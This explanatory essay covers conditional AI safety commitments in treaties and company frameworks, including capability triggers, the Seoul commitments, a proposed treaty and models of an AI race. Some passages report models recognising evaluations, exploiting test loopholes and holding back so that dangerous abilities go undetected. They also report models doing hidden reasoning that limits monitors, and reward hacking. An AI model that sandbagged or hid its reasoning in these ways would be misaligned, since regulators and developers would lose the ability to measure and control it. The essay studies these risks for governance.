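# Conditional and non-quantitative commitments with review conferences in AI safety agreements

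## How a conditional, reviewable agreement works

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if a stated event occurs. States have long put such promises into agreements on weapons, disease and pollution. These agreements often also include duties described only in words, because the states could not agree on a number, and schedule meetings, called review conferences, to judge how the agreement is working and what should change. The same combination could be used for AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as cyber attacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and a loss of human control over the systems. Governments cannot yet measure these dangers well and disagree about how near they are.

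### Promises by states and promises by companies

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Typically a state signs the text, ratifies it (confirms its acceptance through its own constitutional procedure) and becomes a Party, which means it must keep the agreement. An agreement called a convention or protocol can also be a treaty, since its status depends on what the states intend. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legal force as the default for significant agreements between states unless the states indicate otherwise.

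A framework convention is a treaty in which the Parties accept general duties and set up procedures for adding detail later, usually through protocols. For example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer contained mostly general language, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. In a political declaration, governments state what they intend to do without making it legally binding. The states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

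Whether an agreement is a treaty or a declaration affects what happens after a breach. An injured Party to a treaty can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate measures, such as withdrawing an equivalent concession. A government that sees others ignore a declaration can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether the legal form makes much difference to behaviour when no court can rule on breaches of the treaty, but they infer from the care states take over the wording that states believe it does. Governments can also come to expect the conduct described in a declaration and later write it into a treaty.

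An AI company's promise has no counterparty of this kind. Unless national law adopts the promise, the company writes it, may rewrite it, and usually decides for itself whether the condition has occurred. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a threshold at the point where its own AI doubles its pace of research, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to spend 11 weeks examining that judgement. METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls within that range, and no outside body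 has the authority to decide whether the company has reached it. Access like METR's is also at the company's discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A state that ratifies a treaty owes it to the other Parties to comply, and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. But companies build most of the models that worry governments, so each Party has to turn its promise into national rules that its developers must obey. The arrangement can fail between the Parties or between a government and its own industry.

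### How binding, how precise, how much delegated

Abbott and colleagues compare international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how clearly the text specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is the extent to which states authorise a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Each can vary independently of the others.

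The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union rate high on obligation and precision because they were binding and exact, and low on delegation because no court had the power to interpret them. A safety duty stated without numbers, such as "Parties shall keep advanced AI systems under human control", would rate high on obligation but low on precision and delegation if it were in a treaty, as the 1985 ozone convention does. The same duty in a declaration would rate low on all three.

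Imprecise rules do less damage when their interpretation is delegated to a third party. Domestic legislators write both exact rules ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour") and general standards ("do not drive recklessly"), and the standards work because courts decide in each case what counts as reckless. The competition rules of the early European Economic Community were also mostly imprecise, until European courts and officials built up a detailed body of law around them. Such institutions are rare between states, so general rules are usually interpreted by "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern", as Abbott and colleagues put it, and each government judges its own compliance. A review conference partly remedies this because the Parties interpret the wording together rather than individually, although they are still not an independent third party.

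Two qualifications matter for AI. First, a precise rule is not necessarily a demanding one. Drivers who would normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Second, how much a condition weakens a duty depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. Most arms control agreements let a Party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which makes the Party the sole judge. If others can observe whether a condition has been met, a Party owes as much once it is met as it would under an unconditional duty.

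### One clause, from duty to revision

Suppose that twenty states adopt a treaty with the following (invented) clause:

> If an AI model that a company develops in a Party's territory can break into an electricity grid's control systems without human direction, that Party shall prevent the model's release until safeguards reliably stop users from putting it to that use.

A conditional duty is an obligation to act only if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. If the duty is to stop the release of any model that meets a certain description, each party has to prepare before such a model exists. It needs a law that allows it to stop a release, and it needs someone to test models. Careful drafters would make testing a separate, unconditional duty, because a government that doesn't test models won't find out when one meets the trigger.

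In March a Northland company finishes a new model. The national AI institute tests it on a replica of a grid network, and the model breaks in on four attempts out of ten. The institute concludes that the model "can" break in, and Northland orders the company to withhold it. The institute's finding triggers this duty, so the treaty has to name the body that makes the finding. The company adds safeguards, the institute tests the model again, and in June the government lifts the order.

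The following January, Northland sends the other Parties a self-report on how it has carried out its duties. The report covers which models Northland tested and how, what it ordered, and why it relented. In the peer review that follows, the other nineteen governments read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting, where one of them asks why the institute stopped at ten attempts. The reviewers are still relying on evidence that Northland chose to supply. Verification would require evidence that Northland does not control, such as a test of the same model by a foreign team.

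In the third year the Parties hold a review conference. Delegates compare the reports and find that Northland accepted safeguards as reliable only if they stopped 99 attacks in 100, while a neighbour required only 80. A third Party, which has a large AI industry, has never reported a trigger. Meanwhile, models have become able to attack water systems, which the clause does not cover.

The delegates can record a shared interpretation of "reliably" in the conference's final document. If the testing procedure is in a technical annex, they may be able to change it by adjustment, which is faster than formal amendment. Adding water systems changes the duty itself, so it probably requires an amendment that each Party must ratify. The delegates might also add a condition that relaxes the restriction once grid operators have installed better defences. The next round of reports is then based on the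 revised terms.

The Northland clause is conditional. It is also non-quantitative, meaning that it sets no numerical limit or target. Neither property makes it vague. A commitment is vague if its wording lets Parties reasonably disagree about whether it applies or whether they have met it. A commitment can have any one of these three properties without the others, as some real and invented wordings show.

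| Wording | Conditional? | Numerical? | Vague? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be" | No | No | No |
| Developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | At the edges |
| Parties "provide for high labor standards" | No | No | Yes |
| The Northland clause | Yes | No | In places, chiefly "reliably" |
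| If AI poses a serious risk, Parties take appropriate measures | Yes | No | Yes, in trigger and duty alike |

The archives rule comes from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and the phrase about labour comes from a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement. The reporting rule paraphrases a 2023 US executive order, and it shows that a rule can be vague even when it includes a number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that experts disagree about whether a count of computation should cover only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and use.

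### Why negotiators might choose this form for AI

The most popular number for an AI agreement is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its advantages are that computing hardware is physical, detectable and countable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain, and that more training computation tends to produce a more capable model. But the thresholds in the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. No one expects a figure to last, either, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. One proposed treaty would have its Parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers propose revising thresholds every couple of months.

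Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but the science is immature. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can shift the results considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might cause harm. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may also be harmless, since a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Giving evaluators closer access helps only to a limited extent. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what they found most informative.

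Capabilities are also moving faster than diplomacy. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the length of task leading models can complete, which METR calls the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and the researchers fit a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model runs for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,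 and the people timed on them are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. If negotiators set a limit based on this year's models, it could be obsolete before their legislatures ratify it.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for treaty drafters, who would have to write any limit as a level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30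 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress also varies across kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

A conditional duty lets governments sign an agreement while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Expert views vary widely. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a reasonable chance of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months. Most of those who worry about extreme risks expect them to be a few years away, and critics dispute the premises altogether. A government that thinks the danger remote can sign because it expects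 the trigger never to be met, while an alarmed government signs because it expects to need the promise soon. This arrangement is fair only if both would recognise the trigger when it came. Vague wording also makes signing easier, but it leaves the parties unable to determine whose forecast was right. Abbott and colleagues regard such imprecision as generally a deliberate political choice and seldom a failure of drafting.

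An agreement built on a non-quantitative commitment can still use numbers. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which a compute threshold selects the models that need close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes audits those models and may pause their development if the risks are "unacceptable". The threshold only determines which models the institutes audit, while any requirement to pause depends on how they interpret "unacceptable".

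As of December 2026, the existing texts include the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty; the Seoul commitments, which AI companies made that same year; the understandings between the United States and China; and the Carolina Principles. Britain hopes to add a Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for it, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Researchers have drafted more ambitious schemes, including a framework convention on global AI challenges and a treaty that would cap training compute worldwide.

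## Duties triggered by what an AI system can do

An if-then commitment is a duty triggered by something an AI system can do. Under the Northland clause, for example, the government must stop a model's release if the model can break into a grid's control systems. Northland had little trouble applying the clause, because its institute already had a suitable test and the result was clear. Drafters cannot count on either, so they have to settle eight things in advance.

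### The parts of a trigger

The table completes the Northland clause with invented terms and shows what goes wrong if drafters leave each one out.

| Part | The Northland clause, completed | If the text omits it |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | How often the model breaks into a replica grid network without human help | Parties run different tests and cannot compare the results |
| Threshold | 20% of attempts | "Can" means one success in a thousand to one government and most of the time to another |
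| Who tests | The national AI institute, on a copy of the model without safeguards | The developer chooses the tests and reports its own score |
| Who decides | The institute's director | Testers produce a score, but nobody has the authority to act on it |
| Standard of proof | The duty applies unless the institute is 90% confident that the model is below the threshold | The same uncertain score clears a model in one country and stops it in another |
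| Required response | The government withholds the model from release | Parties agree that the model is dangerous and then do as they like |
| Deadline | Seven days after the finding | The order arrives when the model is already on sale |
| Default | A model with no valid result after 60 days counts as over the threshold | A developer escapes the duty by delaying the test |

The standard of proof also determines how much testing the institute has to do. A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The institute therefore needs eleven straight failures to be 90% confident that a model's success rate is below 20%.

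When a measurement is noisy, the standard of proof can determine whether a duty applies. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If a treaty set its trigger at 20 hours, the model would fall below it on METR's best estimate, but not if the developer had to rule out a horizon of 20 hours or more.

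Choosing what to measure is harder still, and the two leading American developers disagreed about it in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers can measure it after a model's initial training, before they turn the model into a product.

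Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure, which he calls loss, is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models and their scores on an index Anthropic uses to compare general capability.

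| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the loss figure. He warned too that a cap on initial training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. A combination is harder to manipulate, but drafters have to specify what happens when the measures conflict.

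Pachocki's proposal also does not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Setting a limit would be difficult because small differences on this scale accompany large differences in ability. OpenAI's figure (the logarithm of perplexity) fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for models that consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Companies also train on different data and divide text into pieces differently, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another.

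Even when a measure sounds simple, whether a duty applies can depend on the verb used to define it. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A duty that began when AI "does half" of a developer's research would already apply if any participation counted, but 26% is well short of half if only work led by AI counted.

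### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Companies wrote if-then commitments for AI before governments asked them to. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy defines levels of capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels.

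Early commitments of this kind were often vague. Karnofsky (2024) defended this vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that research thorough enough to justify precise rules could easily take decades. In his view, companies should therefore treat their commitments like the first version of a product, releasing something basic and improving it as problems appear. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it left open. The argument is weaker for treaties because they are much slower to revise, so a treaty that starts with a rough trigger needs a quick way to refine it.

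In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to define:

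- the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with specific examples
- how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- what it would do if a model reached or exceeded one

In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

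The Seoul text calls for a threshold and a response but leaves most other parts of the duty open. Companies may define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or how people will use the model. They may consult outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate", but each company assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. The text contains no standard of proof, no deadline for responding and no default rule for when evidence is missing.

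At the end of the summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. With shared thresholds, each company would not have had to invent its own.

Many companies missed the Paris deadline. By November 2025, nine months after the summit, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, and more than half of these frameworks had appeared during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The number of signatories had grown to 20 by then. Eight of them had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

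The published frameworks differ most in what they require once a model crosses a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks as of February 2026 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's policy was to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a matching standard. Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. Nvidia required a detailed assessment that an independent committee had to approve for models with the highest risk score, but did not commit to a particular outcome. Most thresholds were described in words. OpenAI's "high" level, for example, covered models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, used benchmark scores instead.

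Bengio and colleagues found that companies' frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. They also found little outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would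 make the final decision. The grades apply to the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Immature science does not explain all the weaknesses, since a framework that combined the best practices already used in the industry's frameworks would have scored 54%.

These gaps now matter in law as well. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A government that meets its treaty obligations by ordering companies to follow their own policies would have the same problem.

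### What developers did when a threshold came near

Developers have acted on biological weapons thresholds without proof that a model had crossed one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulation as one way to test whether a model poses this kind of risk. Novices attempt simulated versions of the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate.

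According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. They released the models with stronger safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent in July. In effect, both companies treated an inconclusive test as enough to trigger the duty to strengthen safeguards.

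These cases are good evidence that a developer will act on an uncertain trigger when the response is to add safeguards. They are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it had to stop, since both companies could still release their products.

Anthropic judged that it had not reached its threshold for AI-driven research, but METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed cast doubt on that judgement. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

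Both readings are defensible. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If the policy counts only the part that AI caused, a company whose pace has doubled may still be below the threshold. The result also depends on which models are counted. One estimate of the speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic was using internally. The trigger has a measure, a numerical threshold and an outside tester, but no independent decision-maker, standard of proof or rule for disputed evidence, so Anthropic's own judgement stands.

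Developers have also rewritten their thresholds. Anthropic revised its 2023 policy after a year, citing lessons learned and its view that risk governance in the field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Bengio and colleagues record that version 2.2 still listed the safety levels from the fourth upwards as not yet defined, so the company had promised to respond to dangers without having set the thresholds for responding. Some revision is unavoidable when the science is young, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain their revisions publicly. However, Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments seemed to have become weaker without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards without a record of what it changed and why.

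### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and two colleagues propose a treaty that would give the decision to public bodies. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which first outlined the idea in *Time* magazine the year before. The treaty would work in four steps.

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, decide how developers calculate it, and revise it over time. They may add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and it has no exemption for an international research laboratory.
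2. The institutes, or other public bodies, audit every model above the threshold during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. Auditors get to examine some or all of the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms can check the developer's security and management.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an "unacceptable" risk through loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that risks are below set levels.
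4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the Parties must ensure that the developer pauses work on the model.

The proposal is clear about who tests, who decides and what happens next, where company frameworks tend to be weakest. But it does not define "unacceptable", and its standard of proof is ambiguous. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, the duty to pause applies if they determine that it *does*. If an institute finishes its audit and is still unsure, as the developers were in 2025, the developer has to stop under the first sentence but may continue under the second.

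The rule could require developers to show that a model is safe or the institutes to show that it is dangerous, and there are serious arguments for each reading. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. But Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of this rule could stop every model above the compute threshold. If the institutes have to prove danger instead, the many models for which the evidence is ambiguous will all go ahead.

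Righetti, another researcher they cite, would first ask what result would convince policymakers and the public that a pause was justified, then design a test that could produce it. One example is a randomised trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Agreeing on such a trial in advance would define "unacceptable" for that one risk, although trials with human participants are slow.

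The second weakness is that institutes may disagree. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because these tests require security clearances and access to company secrets. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect institutes to recognise each other's results. Each government would then test its own industry's most valuable products, and the others would have to trust its findings. A Party may also split the role among several bodies. Research from 2024 identified five Chinese institutions that shared the functions of one institute. The proposed provisions contain no procedure for settling disputes. Drafters could let any three institutes impose a 30-day hold on a model while a joint team repeats the test, but this would also allow three rivals to delay a competitor's model.

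The third weakness is that the tests are unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model recognises a test and holds back, its score falls below its real ability, and the trigger stays unmet while every Party appears to be complying.

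The same problem affects tests of how a model behaves. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's automated misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of evaluations complicates this result. He also acknowledged that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which limits what monitors can learn from the written reasoning.

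Drafters can respond by limiting what a test result can prove. A low score should not clear a model that shows signs of having recognised the test, and the clause's default should apply instead. Institutes can also look at ordinary use. Anthropic's monitors, for instance, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents, according to Infobae. An outside institute would need access to such records. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with some voluntarily.

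### How early the trigger has to come

A trigger set at the dangerous level comes too late if safeguards take time to build. Drafters can estimate how much earlier it must come from two figures: the delay before safeguards are ready, and the time in which the measured capability doubles. Over the delay, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

Suppose safeguards take 9 months to put in place and the capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does. In 9 months the capability would double 2.5 times, growing by a factor of about 5.7 (2^2.5). The trigger must therefore be set at less than a fifth of the dangerous level. If a 40-hour time horizon were dangerous (an invented figure), the duty would have to begin at about 7 hours.

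| Total delay | Growth during the delay | Latest safe trigger, if 40 hours is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 4 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 1.25 hours |

The delay includes the time needed for testing and government decisions as well as engineering. If an institute tests models every three months, a model may cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. That extends the delay from 9 months to 12 and lowers the trigger from 7 hours to 4. Each month saved by a deadline for the government's decision allows the trigger to be about 20% higher.

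The trigger must be set even lower to allow for measurement error. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its best estimate. The trigger would have to be about one thirty-first of the dangerous level, or roughly an hour and a quarter in the example, to allow for both an error that large and a 9-month delay.

The calculation assumes steady growth on a scale with no upper limit, but real progress is less regular. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. The formula also does not suit a success rate like the one in the Northland clause, which cannot exceed 100% and might rise from almost zero to more than half in a single generation of models. For such a measure, drafters would need an easier test that models pass sooner, such as breaking into a small office network. METR's doubling time also comes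 mainly from software tasks, so skill at biology may grow at a different rate.

A very early trigger catches many harmless models. If the required response is to stop their release, governments will be pressed to argue that the trigger does not apply. Drafters can avoid much of this pressure by using two triggers. The early one would oblige a Party only to begin full testing and have safeguards built, and the later one would oblige it to withhold the model. Companies already use versions of this arrangement. Google's framework includes early warning tests with alert thresholds, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, begins with cheap preliminary tests.

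The alternative is to set the trigger close to the dangerous level of ability and hold the model back until its safeguards are ready. The early warning then needs to cover only the time needed to detect the ability and order the hold. But 9 months is a long time in this industry, and a government would be reluctant to impose such a hold on its own developers while those in other countries kept working.

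## Duties that depend on what others do

A government that is reluctant to restrain its own developers while foreign ones keep working can ask for a reciprocal condition, which makes its duty depend on what other Parties do, as in "we will if you will". Added to the Northland clause, such a condition might oblige a Party to withhold dangerous models for as long as every other Party with comparable developers does the same.

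Such a condition can change a government's decision even if its view of the danger stays the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, leading to either loss of control or decisive Chinese military superiority, two outcomes it considers equally bad. On these figures, abstaining alone is riskier than building, but abstaining would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

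*The Manhattan Trap* calls this situation a trust dilemma. Each state prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and racing otherwise. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. A reciprocal condition does not settle those expectations by itself. If each government waits for the other to move first, neither will start, even if both have sincerely declared themselves willing.

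### How long cheating can stay hidden

Restraint is harder to sustain when one state would gain by racing while the other state holds back. The table shows illustrative payoffs to one state in each period.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 1 |

The states face a prisoner's dilemma. If they meet only once, each does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

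Repetition gives each state something to lose. Suppose that both restrain until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both race forever. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth d today. Restraint is then worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d).

A cheat whose rival takes k periods to find out gets 4 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards. That is worth

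(4 − 3 × d^k) ÷ (1 − d).

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating when 3 × d^k is at least 1.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Longest delay the agreement survives |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.7 | 3 periods |
| 0.5 | 1 period |

With d at 0.9, restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 29.5 if it stays hidden for 10 periods and 30.6 if it stays hidden for 11. The result also depends on the length of a period. If a period is three months, a d of 0.9 means that the government values a payoff a year away at about two-thirds of the same payoff now, and it will still prefer restraint even if it could hide cheating for two and a half years. A government that values a payoff a year away at only a quarter of the same payoff now (a d of about 0.7) will cheat if it can hide it for a year. Better verification helps an agreement last longer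 by reducing k, while an election, a war or a belief that AI will soon settle the contest can shorten its life by reducing d.

In the model, nobody makes a false accusation. If inspectors sometimes report cheating that did not happen, two honest states could race forever. A milder punishment, such as a few periods of racing or restored sanctions, reduces the harm from such errors but also deters cheating less.

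### When a lead is permanent

The model's most important omission is the possibility of a decisive lead. In the model, the cheated state can always catch up, so both states get 1 per period once the cheating is discovered. But if hidden work gives the cheating state a permanent advantage worth 4 per period, cheating is worth more than restraint at any value of d.

If q is the chance that the cheat's lead has become decisive by the time the other state finds out, restraint is worthwhile only if 3 × d^k × (1 − q) is at least 1. With d at 0.9 and a delay (k) of one period, the agreement can withstand a q of up to 63%. With a delay of 10 periods, it breaks down once q exceeds about 4%. An agreement that looked safe with slow detection therefore has almost no margin if governments believe that a lead could be decisive.

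Models of AI races often assume that the race has an end. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers compete over a number of rounds for a final prize. An unsafe developer skips precautions, moves faster and takes the whole prize if its rival is careful, but risks discovery in each round. Suppose the race takes a careful developer 20 rounds and an unsafe one 10, and the chance of discovery is 10% per round. The unsafe developer then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing undetected. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Copying can punish a cheat only while rounds remain.

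Whether a lead in AI could be decisive is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the question as key because fear of a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible governments to cut corners. It quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "lead" is too vague for this argument. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and an advantage in one release may vanish with the next. To be decisive, a lead has to defeat the other side's countermeasures, work at scale and last. Bauschard adds that a large lead can itself provoke conflict, since the trailing state may decide to act before the gap becomes permanent.

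The game also leaves out accidents that harm both states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include them in a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, and the cost of losing control of it, which may exceed the value of winning. Four outcomes are possible:

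- If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing any assurance.
- If both fear it less than they fear the other's victory, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both would pause if they trusted the other to do so.
- A leader may also pause while the state behind sees its chance and races.

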